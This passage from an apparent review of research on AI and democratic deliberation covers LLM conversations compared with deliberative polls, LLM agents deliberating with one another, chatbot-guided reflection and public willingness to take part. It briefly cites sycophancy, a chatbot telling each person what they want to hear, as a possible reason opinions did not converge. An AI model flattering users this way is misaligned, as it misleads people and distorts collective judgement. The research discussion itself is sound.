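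Something like this may have happened in the experiment, on a smaller scale. In the deliberative polls, people's opinions moved closer together, with the standard deviation of their ratings falling by 0.13. After the LLM conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot ones. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not measurably change after the LLM conversations. The difference between the rise in spread and the change among people who had talked about travel fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the LLMs failed to bring people together than that they drove them apart.

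Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be the reason. A chatbot that tells Ana and Dev what each wants to hear won't bring their views closer together, whereas in a deliberative poll they might have to answer each other's arguments. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The association held within political parties and among people who started with similar opinions, so it is less likely that one group produced the whole result. But these are still averages over many people. To vote as a person would on reflection, a delegate would need to know how that particular person's view would change, and nobody in this experiment went through both processes.

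Even the averages need careful reading, because a deliberative poll is an imperfect guide to what people would want. Experts choose what the briefing material includes. If that material and the text LLMs learn from share a slant, both will push opinion the same way, whether or not the slant is justified. An LLM that gave people better information than the briefing did could also move them in the opposite direction for good reasons. Partly for this last reason, Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls. They see a large difference as a reason to investigate. Such a difference would be especially worrying if the model's influence also benefited the company that made it.

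### LLMs deliberating with one another

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares deliberation among people with deliberation among LLMs, using results first presented in *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*. Groups of five LLM agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 1,980 runs, 1,320 included a discussion, in which every agent spoke twice. In the other 660, the agents took the survey twice without a discussion.

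The survey asked each agent to rate a list of considerations, such as whether private insurers have too much influence, and to rank several policies. The people in the assemblies had answered the same questions before and after deliberating. From the answers, Flechtner calculates the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also rank the policies alike. For each pair of people, take the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Then

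DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs.

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.3 and the DRI is 0.4. If both correlations are −0.6, the DRI is 1, the highest possible score, although the two people disagree about nearly everything. Their ratings of the considerations at least reflect why they disagree about the policies. The index therefore doesn't reward a group for reaching agreement.

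| | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between members' answers, before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The scores in the first row are for qualities such as giving reasons and showing respect, and the LLMs did about as well on these as people. The people in this row took part in a different event, a European deliberative poll. The other rows are for LLMs that received detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Their gain in DRI was less than a third of the gain among people. The LLMs' gain was largest for the Fremantle bridge and negative for Swiss healthcare reform and for a policy on begging in Uppsala, although results for single topics are uncertain.

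Flechtner concludes that LLM deliberation is "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". In the transcripts, agents politely added detail to a position they already shared and rarely defended incompatible positions.

The gap in DRI is less certain than the gap in diversity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.20 for people and from about 0 to 0.08 for the LLMs, so they overlap. By contrast, the LLMs began only about a third as far apart as the people, and they were still much closer together at the end. Habermolt's agents likewise wrote very similar opinions when they had little information on a subject. In Flechtner's main experiment, though, the agents had no information about anybody. Most groups were five copies of one model with the same prompt and randomness turned off, so they were unlikely to disagree much. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting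 distance only to about 9.5.

In a smaller test on three topics, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by their views, turned each cluster into a written persona, and gave one persona to each agent. The starting distance between agents rose to 27.7, more than among people, but the DRI did not improve. The agents' agreement increased on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both, and more on the policies.

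This is the closer test of AI delegates, but its design may have produced part of the result. The prompt told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the survey, which gave it a reason not to change its mind. Each cluster also got one of the five seats, whatever its size. On energy policy, one cluster contained 1 of the 29 people and another contained 14, so the simulated group was more divided than the real one. With only 60 discussions, the test can't show how agents would behave if they represented actual people and were allowed to be persuaded.

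Flechtner makes a related objection to the Habermas Machine. People's preference for its statements shows that they find the statements acceptable, but not that they have come to understand one another's reasons. Measuring users' DRI before and after they use the machine would help settle this.

### Reflecting with a chatbot before talking to people

Flechtner is more favourable to AI that leaves deliberation to people, such as prompts that help someone reflect. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public, each person spent seven minutes in one of three ways. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote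 answers to similar questions on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. A difference of 0.31 means that a random chatbot group would have a better discussion than a random video group about 59% of the time. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

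Gemma 4, the LLM that had guided the reflection, also scored the discussions for reasons, respect and similar qualities. If people picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing, it may have scored them higher for it. Li and colleagues did check the scores against another model and against human coding of 108 messages. Even if the scores are right, they measure the kind of quality on which Flechtner's LLMs matched people, though those LLMs reasoned together less well than people did.

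The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. Those who used it changed theirs during the reflection, before hearing from the group, while the others changed theirs after the discussion. If a chatbot like this did have a slant, it would influence people before other participants could object.

Researchers in Finland ran a randomised experiment in spring 2026 that could show more about the results of such discussions, but they have not yet published their findings on the effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes the event, in which 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups for about two hours. Each group had a trained human facilitator and wrote three recommendations on the use of AI in their studies. The experiment separately varied whether groups used AI to learn about the subject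 and whether they used it to bring their views together (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*). Students' feedback was very positive overall.

### Who would take part?

Everyone in these experiments had already agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans, chosen to match the adult population, whether they would want to take part. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, attributed the task to AI, and the other three attributed it to human moderators.

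With human moderators, 47.4% of answers expressed willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% with AI. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. On the seven-point scales, both drops were about 0.3 points. People were especially wary of using AI to summarise and organise arguments, which many experts consider its most promising use. They minded it much less for checking facts. Of the 761 people who had firmly rejected taking part at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

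The design may exaggerate the difference because each person saw both versions, which draws attention to the contrast. A real invitation would mention only one. People could also say they were interested without committing to take part.

These results seem to conflict with those of Parisi and colleagues, whose participants preferred a facilitator, and with the preference for the Habermas Machine's statements over human mediators' statements. One explanation is that people become more favourable to AI once they have used it. The Germans were judging a one-sentence description, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience might make people more supportive. Their own data support this only slightly. People who used AI more were a little less put off from taking part, but their expectations of how good the discussion would be with AI were no higher than other people's. But using AI at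 work is not the same as using it in a political discussion.

Another explanation is that people who dislike AI rarely end up rating it. Parisi and colleagues recruited paid volunteers online, who reported using AI fairly often, even for personal matters such as resolving conflicts. In Germany, the drop in willingness was concentrated among people who saw large risks or few benefits in AI, and it nearly disappeared among those who viewed AI favourably.

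Both findings can therefore be true of the same system. Suppose half of a population is sceptical of AI, and 50% of the enthusiasts and 45% of the sceptics would join a discussion with human moderators. With AI, the enthusiasts are just as willing, but only 30% of the sceptics would join. Overall willingness drops from 47.5% to 40%, about as much as in Germany, and the sceptics' share of the participants drops from 47% to 38%. The participants may rate the system very highly, but they no longer represent the population. This would matter most when the subject is AI itself, as it was for the Finnish students.

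The studies also asked different questions. Someone can like a statement or find a summary helpful and still object to an AI running a public consultation. To separate these explanations, organisers could randomly assign people to be invited to a discussion with either an AI or a human facilitator, record who attends, and ask all attendees to rate the discussion.
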